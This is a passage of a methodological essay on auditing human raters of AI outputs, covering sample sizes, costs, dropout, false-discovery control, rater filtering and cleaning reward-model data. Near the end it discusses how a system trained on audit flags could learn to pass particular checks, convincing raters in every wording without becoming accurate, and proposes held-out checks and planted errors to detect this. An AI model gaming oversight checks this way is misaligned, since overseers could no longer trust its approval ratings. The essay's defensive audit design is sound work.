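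Some experts cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, found recruiters offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, even the 194 verdicts for a 60% share would cost $3,880. According to AITraining.jobs, median rates varied widely by platform, from $20 to $141 an hour for law roles and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, partly because platforms hire in different countries. Advertised rates may also differ from actual pay.

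Crowd pay varies less in the studies covered here. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour, close to the $16 in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), which had 428 people compare pairs of AI-designed interfaces.

The time per verdict can matter as much as the wage. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took a median of 5 to 7 seconds to choose between two kidney patients described by a short list of features. At 7 seconds each and $12 an hour, 3,140 verdicts would cost $73. The trained annotators in *PRIMEAPE* averaged 12 minutes a pair, so the same number of verdicts would take them 628 hours and cost about $7,500 at the same wage. An auditor should time her own task in the pilot.

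### The cheapest number of verdicts per rater

Asking each rater for a single verdict avoids the design effect, but it means paying a new person to read the instructions every time. If instructions and practice take ten minutes, they cost $2 per rater at $12 an hour. The cheapest number of verdicts per rater is:

m = √((cost per rater / cost per verdict) × (1 − r) / r)

With $2 per rater, $0.60 per verdict and an r of 0.05, m is about 8. To detect a 52.5% first-position share, the options compare as follows:

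| Verdicts per rater | Raters | Verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,140 | 3,140 | $8,164 |
| 8 | 530 | 4,240 | $3,604 |
| 50 | 217 | 10,830 | $6,932 |

The best number of verdicts per rater is the same at any hourly wage, because a higher wage raises the cost per rater and the cost per verdict in the same proportion. The number rises if recruitment is expensive or training takes longer. In a narrow specialism, an auditor may not find 530 qualified people and may have to collect more verdicts from each rater available.

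### Dropout

Audits that need a second session lose raters. Of the 1,410 participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. Of those who passed, 404 (33%) completed at least three sessions, 318 (26%) completed at least four, and 132 (11%) completed all five. With the same rates of dropout and failed checks, an auditor who wants 100 attentive raters to complete three sessions has to recruit about 350 people, or about 1,070 for five sessions.

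The sessions people complete before dropping out still cost money. If each of the 1,227 people completed at least one session, between a third and a half of their sessions came from people whom the researchers had to exclude from the analysis for completing too few.

Two sessions are enough for most audits. Suppose an auditor wants 100 raters to complete two one-hour sessions of 20 verdicts each, and expects half of those who start to return. She pays for 200 first sessions and 100 second ones, which costs $3,600 at $12 an hour or $27,000 at $90. She gets 2,000 pairs of verdicts, at $1.80 a pair at the lower rate, compared with $1.20 if everyone had returned. A bonus for finishing could pay for itself if it brings back enough people.

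Dropout can also distort the results, since raters who return may be more careful than those who leave. The auditor can check for this by comparing the two groups' first-session verdicts. The auditor should also randomly assign each item's version, original or new, only after a rater returns. The assignment then can't affect who returns, so the comparison with the baseline stays fair.

### Small repeated subsets

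Ghafouri and colleagues accept that fully checking every rating would be expensive. They argue that repeating a small subset of items can still show whether the data are sound, but leave open how little a developer could spend and still improve the data.

For a project collecting 10,000 verdicts at $0.60 each, repeating 500 of them adds $300 to a budget of $6,000. If the baseline flip rate is 25%, 500 repeats would be enough to estimate it to within about 4 points, or somewhat less precisely if a few raters supply most of them. Even 100 repeats would give a margin of 8 or 9 points, enough to distinguish a task with 10% flips from one with 30%.

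A subset this small is much less useful for measuring the effect of a change. If the auditor shows half of the 500 repeats unchanged and half with the sides swapped, the smallest excess she can detect is about 11 flips per hundred, which would take individual shifts of around 33 points. But she doesn't need repeats to measure a position bias that most raters share. If the software randomises and records the sides for all 10,000 verdicts, she can detect a first-position share as small as 51.4%, or slightly larger once she allows for the design effect, without paying for extra verdicts.

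### Two-stage and sequential audits

A two-stage audit uses cheap data to decide where to spend more. In the first stage, the auditor analyses ordinary work, in which sides and orders are randomised, along with a small set of repeats. In the second, she pays for dedicated tests of the changes that produced a net shift and of any task with a high flip rate. These tests need new verdicts because, if she picks the largest of ten shifts from the first stage, chance has probably inflated it, and reusing the same verdicts would bias the final estimate.

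A sequential audit repeats the same test as verdicts arrive, so that the auditor can stop early. Each check is another opportunity for a false alarm, so five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% level raise the overall risk of one from 5% to about 14%.

An auditor who checks the results halfway and again at the end can keep the total false-positive risk at 5% by setting a stricter threshold of 2.9% for each check before she starts. To detect a 52.5% first-position share with 80% power, she then has to plan for about 3,490 independent verdicts instead of 3,140, but she may be able to stop at 1,745.

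| True first-position share | Average verdicts used |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,430 |
| 52.5% | about 2,680 |
| 55% | about 1,780 |

The sequential plan therefore costs about 9% more if there is no effect, and saves about 15% if the effect is as large as the auditor planned for, or over 40% if it is twice as large. With crowdworkers at $0.60 a verdict, the 15% saving is only about $280. With experts at $90 an hour, it is about $2,100 and may justify the extra planning. Sequential testing is less suited to repeats with a long washout interval, because she can't check any results until the second session.

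Skipping some planned verdicts is another way to save money. *Minority Reports* (2025) works out when this reduces the cost of labelling data to a fixed standard of accuracy. Meeting that standard may require additional verdicts to replace some of those skipped, so skipping saves money only if the total still falls. In an audit, software that skips verdicts it predicts will be unusual will remove the flips the auditor is trying to count.

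### Averaging a rater's repeated answers

A developer can also use repeat verdicts to improve the training data. If a rater's scores for the same item vary at random, averaging several of them gives a better estimate of her settled view. For example, if her scores from two occasions correlate at 0.6 across items, two sets of two-score averages would correlate at 0.75, and two sets of three-score averages would correlate at 0.82.

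For choices between two responses, the equivalent is to take the majority of three verdicts. If a rater chooses her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority will match it about 95% of the time. She needs to give a third verdict only when her first two disagree. With an 86% rate, this happens for 24% of items, so she would see each item 2.24 times on average.

The gain may be much smaller for a whole pool of raters. If the 86% averages raters who never vary with raters who answer at random, the majority of three verdicts is no better than a single verdict, because the random raters have no settled view to recover.

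Repeating a question also can't correct errors that the rater makes every time. Asking a second person usually helps more, as with the fingerprint examiners, because averaging across people reduces the effect of both differences of opinion and each rater's inconsistency. If each source of variation contributes a standard deviation of 10 points to a score, one verdict has an error of about 14 points as an estimate of the pool's view. Averaging it with a second verdict from the same person reduces the error to about 12 points, and averaging it with a verdict from someone else reduces it to 10.

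Asking the same person again still makes sense when few people are qualified, or when the developer wants to learn one individual's preferences. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices, and one type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Averaging repeated answers could reduce that gap by giving the models cleaner training data. Some of the gap would remain, because an unstable person's next choice is hard to predict.

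## Flagging single outputs or describing the rater pool

An auditor may want to find single outputs whose approval depends on presentation, such as a medical answer that most raters accept in one wording and reject in another. Or she may want to know how strongly presentation affects a rater pool's verdicts in general. Finding single outputs takes far more verdicts than describing the pool.

Flagging single outputs is worth the expense when one output matters a great deal. If a developer plans to release a system partly because judges accepted one debate transcript about its safety, the judges' consistency on other transcripts gives little assurance about that one. Rare cases also matter because training can make them more common. The average shift over many ordinary outputs could be close to zero even if a few outputs were approved because of their phrasing. Once the auditor finds such an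 output, the developer can hold it back, send it to an expert or leave it out of the training data.

But most decisions about rating work, such as whether to randomise sides, rewrite the instructions, schedule breaks or hire different raters, affect every output. For these, the auditor can combine verdicts from all the outputs. About 3,140 independent verdicts are enough to detect a 52.5% first-position share, even if they are spread over 1,000 outputs with about three each. Testing each of those outputs separately for a fall in approval from 70% to 50% would take 186,000 verdicts ("Sample size and cost").

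A result about a rater pool should also state who is in it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners' replies, reports two reliabilities for the average score from three models: 0.93 (where 1 is perfect) if the models stand for any capable model, and 0.98 if the result is only about those three. For human raters, this is the choice between treating them as random or fixed ("Sample size and cost").

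### False flags

Suppose presentation matters for 1% of 1,000 outputs, and the auditor tests each output with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. She will catch 8 of the 10 affected outputs. She will also flag about 50 of the 990 unaffected ones, so only about one flag in seven will be right. If presentation mattered for 20% of the outputs, the same test would give 160 true flags and 40 false ones.

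The auditor doesn't know the true share in advance and can't reliably infer it from the number of flags. If no output were affected, she would still expect about 50 flags, give or take 7, so a total of 58 is weak evidence that any of them is real.

False-discovery control limits the share of flags that are wrong. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts from each output's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if presentation had no effect. To keep that share to 10% on average, the auditor sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0001, the second with 0.0002, and so on up to 0.1. She finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and flags that output and every output before it.

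For example, the five smallest p-values might be 0.00003, 0.00015, 0.00035, 0.00038 and 0.0009. The third is above its threshold of 0.0003, but the fourth is below its threshold of 0.0004. If no later p-value is below its threshold, she flags the first four outputs. The 10% limit is an average over many audits, and it is most reliable when different raters judge each output, because shared raters make the tests depend on each other.

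The stricter thresholds also cause the auditor to miss more. With the same 186 verdicts per output, she would find only about 2 of the 10 affected outputs. Reaching 8 again would take about 410 verdicts per output. It is cheaper to run the original test and then retest only the flagged outputs, with about 410 new verdicts each and an error rate of 1%:

| Plan for 1,000 outputs, 10 of them affected | Verdicts | True flags | False flags |
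|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% error rate | 186,000 | 8 | 50 |
| One test, false discoveries limited to 10% | 186,000 | about 2 | fewer than 1 |
| One larger test, same limit | about 410,000 | 8 | about 1 |
| First test, then a larger retest of flagged outputs | about 210,000 | 7 or 8 | fewer than 1 |

Even the cheapest plan that works costs about $126,000 at $0.60 a verdict. Few developers will spend that to find eight outputs unless they can first narrow the 1,000 down to those where an error would be serious.

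### Partial pooling

A flag gives only a yes or a no. Partial pooling estimates the size of the shift for every output, and pulls the noisier estimates closer to the average:

estimated shift = average shift + w × (measured shift − average shift)

w = variance of true shifts / (variance of true shifts + sampling variance)

Suppose that rewording lowers approval by 5 points on average, and that the true shifts have a standard deviation of 8 points across outputs. For one output, approval fell by 30 points. If 20 raters judged each version, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 16 points, so w is 0.2 and the estimated fall for this output is about 10 points. With 200 raters per version, w rises to 0.72 and the estimated fall is about 23 points.

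The auditor never sees the true shifts, but she can estimate how much they vary. With 20 raters per version, the measured shifts in this example would have a standard deviation of about 18 points. Subtracting the sampling variance (16²) from the measured variance (18²) leaves 68, which gives an estimated standard deviation of about 8 points for the true shifts.

Partial pooling works well when most outputs are affected a little and some more than others, but badly when a few are affected a lot and the rest not at all. In the earlier case, where 10 outputs in 1,000 have a true shift of 20 points, the true shifts have a standard deviation of about 2 points. An affected output with a measured shift of 20 points would get a pooled estimate of less than 2. An auditor worried about rare but serious cases should therefore test for them, and use partial pooling only to rank outputs or describe their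 spread.

### Whether raters or items vary more

If inconsistency comes mainly from certain raters, a developer can train or replace them, but if it comes mainly from certain items, new raters will also be inconsistent on those items.

In the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters were similarly consistent, while items varied much more. The most consistent of the 16 raters repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%. The standard deviation was 4.3 points between raters and 16.3 between items. Chance inflates the spread between items more, because each item's figure comes from only 16 repeated labels and each rater's from 200. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points between raters and 11 between items. Removing it in the same way as for the shifts leaves about 3 points between raters and 12 between items, so the items still varied about four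 times as much.

The spread between raters may be unusually small in this study. All of them had a perfect approval record on the recruitment platform and came back for the second round, which probably excluded the most careless people.

Keswani and colleagues modelled how often each participant stuck to their usual choice of kidney patient, adjusting for how close the two patients were by that participant's own weights. The remaining variance was about three times as large between people as between pairs of patients, though the figure for pairs is rough because only six pairs were repeated. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Keswani and colleagues had already adjusted for closeness, the main reason some items are less stable than others. Closeness also depends on the person, since a hard choice for one rater may be easy for another.

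The best-known audit in which judges differed in consistency, *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008), analysed four years of a competition in which panels of four experts tasted 30 wines at a time. Some of the samples were the same wine, poured three times from one bottle. Of the 65 to 70 judges who took part each year, about 10% kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine.

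A follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), proposed that a judge should have a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 to be called an expert. Weighted kappa here measures how well judges agree with themselves, correcting for chance and penalising large changes more than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in each of two studies met the standard.

These results are damaging for the competition, but they don't prove that some judges are consistently better than others. A tasting of 30 wines has room for only a few repeats. Even if every judge had the same one-in-ten chance of staying within a medal group, about 10% of them would do so. The same judges would have to come out on top again with new wines to show a real difference in skill. An auditor of people who rate AI outputs should apply the same test before rewarding or dismissing any of them.

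Ordinary rating data can't answer the question, because each person judges each item only once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* also analysed human ratings of the learners' replies. About 62% of the variance came from the replies and 10% from some raters being stricter than others. The other 28% could come from raters' different tastes in particular replies or from inconsistency in each rater's own judgments, and only repeat ratings by the same people could separate the two.

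### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts, which makes the dataset well suited to this kind of comparison. But they deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so filtering would probably reverse fewer labels in a typical dataset.

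The exact figure is uncertain. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe a simulation that drew panels of five raters for each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority label for 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. These counts add up to 28 prompts (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine the two. The simulation also lacks a baseline that removes half of the raters at random. Doing so would change some borderline labels too, so we can't tell how many of the changes are due to consistency.

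"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. Nobody in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied among randomly chosen prompts. Raters with a low ratio counted as consistent.

But the prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who marks everything about self-harm as very harmful will have a low ratio, while one who separates a request for statistics from a request for instructions will have a higher one. Some of the "consistent" raters may have been judging only the topic, which would also help explain why they gave higher harm scores on average. Filtering on this measure could remove some of the most discerning raters. Flips on repeated items would be a much safer basis for filtering.

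Age, education, politics and personality did not usefully predict who was inconsistent by this measure, so a developer can't use them to screen for inconsistency when hiring. In the paper's statistical model, themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratio and individual raters for about a tenth. Some of the difference between themes may again come from how widely their prompts vary in harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves reward models.

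Even with true repeats, a small number per rater is not enough to decide whom to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items for each rater. Suppose that a pool flips 26% of the time on average and that raters' true flip rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, as in the data from Abercrombie and colleagues. If one rater flips on 10 of 20 repeats, partial pooling gives an estimated flip rate of only 28%, because most of the apparent difference is due to chance. A rater who clicks at random would also produce about 10 flips, so the auditor should check how that rater did on clear items before deciding.

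Sparse data have the same effect when software scores raters automatically. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated the reliability of 227 annotators from how well each agreed with the others. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and a few below 0.4. Most of the annotators with the lowest scores had labelled very few items.

### Wrong labels on close calls

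Raters flip most on close calls, so the harm that flips do depends on how much reward models rely on those labels. Wu tested this by reversing 30% of the labels in a set of about 160,000 pairs of responses and training reward models on the result. The comparison was a model trained on the original labels. The table gives the results for the smaller of Wu's two models:

| Labels reversed | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
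|---|---|
| 30%, chosen at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 44% |

Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs was therefore almost as damaging as replacing every label with a random one. The model seems to learn finer distinctions from these pairs and apply them elsewhere, so mislabeling them does harm even though the two responses are nearly as good as each other.

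Wu's experiment probably overstates the harm from random wavering. Wu reversed every label in the closest group, which taught the model the opposite of the original rule. Raters who waver at random on close calls would get only about half of them wrong, and the right and wrong labels would largely cancel out. A shared bias, such as most raters choosing the more confident answer whenever a decision is close, is more like Wu's reversal because its errors all favor the same kind of answer. Net shifts on close pairs are therefore a more urgent problem than flips that cancel out, and the auditor should include enough close pairs to measure them.

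A developer who relies on the usual accuracy tests may not notice the damage. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 points, although its preference changed on 11% of them. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed. So random flips that seem to cancel out can still make a reward model more dependent on superficial features.

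The experiment used two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and larger models may tolerate more errors. But in both, the closest pairs mattered far more than the clearest ones.

### Choosing a response to a flag

If an output is still flagged after a retest, the developer's main options are to collect more verdicts, ask the question differently, give the existing verdicts less weight, or remove them.

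More raters will average out disagreement and wavering, but not a net shift. Counterbalancing the order deals with a position effect. A wording effect is harder to deal with because the wording is part of the output. The developer could have raters judge several rewordings that make the same claims, and use the average of their verdicts as the verdict on the claims.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest comparing how often raters agree with each other and with themselves. If raters disagree with each other but are individually consistent, the output probably divides opinion, and adding raters will measure the split more precisely. If they are also inconsistent individually, the item may be ambiguous or difficult. In their data, 14.5% of items showed the first pattern and 36.5% the second. This scheme is a sensible starting point, though the experts who read the texts could not confirm it.

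When an item is ambiguous, changing the question makes more sense than asking more people the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking about specific qualities separately, giving concrete examples for each score, and adding an "unsure" option. The developer should then collect new verdicts and repeat the audit, because the new question may introduce new problems.

Keswani and colleagues point out that when a rater's verdict changes, the later one is better only if the rater has learned something or thought more carefully. If the rater was tired the second time, the earlier verdict is better. The choice matters because models trained on one session's answers from the least stable people became less accurate over time in three of four tests. Asking raters what changed their mind may help, although the choice-blindness results are a reason not to rely on their explanations alone.

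The evidence on down-weighting is encouraging but mixed. Huang and colleagues first used their reliability scores to estimate the preferred response in each pair, dropping pairs that looked like ties. They then gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. Across two datasets, two language models and three training methods, the full procedure improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. In one case, the share of hard prompts on which the trained model beat a reference model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

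Most of the benefit came from better labels and fewer ambiguous pairs, not from the weighting. In that same case, estimating the preferences and dropping ties without weighting gave 45.4%, while weighting alone gave 42.5%, slightly worse than doing nothing. The share of pairs treated as ties in that dataset rose from 12% to 29%.

Those reliability scores also measure agreement with other raters rather than self-consistency. A rater with steady but unusual views would score badly, while one who shared the crowd's preference for long answers would score well. Weighting raters by their consistency on repeated items would avoid the first problem but not the second, because a rater can consistently prefer long answers.

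Removal is the simplest option, and it usually works better than trying to correct the label. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most successful method removed a pair if most of six reward models contradicted its recorded label. Models trained on the remaining pairs scored higher on all four datasets, as judged by a separate reward model. On one of these, a safety dataset, removal raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the same labels lowered it to 3.2.

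Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from another dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Neither response to such a prompt is clearly better, so reversing the label doesn't help. They also found that some of the flagged labels were correct. A flip in an audit is similarly ambiguous, since it doesn't show which response should win.

Removing flagged pairs can also make results worse. One method that removed pairs only when all six reward models flagged them lowered the safety score to 3.3. All the flags in this benchmark came from models or simple rules, not from repeated human verdicts. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that, without known correct labels, they can't tell how many good pairs each method removed. With flags like those in the first plan of the earlier table, about 50 of the 58 removals would be mistakes. Those mistakes would hardly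 matter in a large dataset of routine answers, but they could matter if the flagged outputs were the only examples of a rare and dangerous request.

A developer should therefore start by retesting flagged outputs and remove them only as a last resort. If the same problem affects many outputs, fixing the rating task is better than repeatedly deleting its results. The developer should also compare models trained with and without the change, using new verdicts from raters outside the original pool, because the original raters would approve of their own biases.

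### Errors that pass

Passing an audit may still be some evidence of accuracy. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared AI raters that differed in model, question wording and answer format. Raters whose scores changed least when the question was reworded tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.71). Internal consistency, or how well a rater's answers about different symptoms fitted together, had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). A rater can score high on internal consistency by forming one general impression and repeating it for every symptom.

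The result comes from AI raters, though an audit of human raters might show the same pattern. A correlation across raters is also weak evidence about any single verdict. Two kinds of error would pass every check.

The first is a consistent misreading of the question, such as taking "harmful" to mean "offensive" and so approving polite but dangerous answers. When only some raters misread it, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for differential item functioning. The auditor compares groups of raters who are equally strict overall and looks for items that one group scores differently. If one group is lenient only on polite answers to dangerous requests, it probably has a different idea of harm. When the whole pool shares the misreading, comparing groups won't reveal it, so the auditor has to interview raters about what they think the question means.

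The other kind is a persuasive error, such as a wrong calculation that looks right to non-experts. Rewording the explanation around it won't expose it, so removing flagged outputs raises the share of persuasive errors among those that remain. Suppose that 100 outputs contain serious mistakes. For 60 of them, approval falls from 70% to 50% when the wording changes, while the other 40 get 95% approval in any wording. A test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 48 of the 60 and 2 of the 40. Removing those 50 would halve the number of outputs with serious mistakes, but raise the share with persuasive errors from 40% to 76%.

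Training on the flags would push further in the same direction. If a developer penalises outputs whose approval depends on wording, the system can avoid the penalty either by being clearly right or by being equally convincing in every wording the auditor tries. This prediction is based on incentives, as is the argument by Bowkis and colleagues about errors that reviewers miss, and the size of the effect is unknown.

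A developer can reduce the risk by using flags to improve the rating task rather than as a training signal. If the developer does train on flags, the auditor should hold out some types of rewording and some raters. If the checks used in training then flag fewer outputs while the held-out checks flag as many as before, the system has learned to pass particular checks without becoming less dependent on presentation.

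Reserved checks can't catch an error that convinces everyone. To test for such errors, the auditor can plant a few outputs with known mistakes among the ordinary ones and count how many the raters approve. The result probably understates how often raters miss mistakes in ordinary outputs, because a mistake that a person wrote for a test may be easier to spot than one that remains after a model has been trained on the same raters' verdicts.
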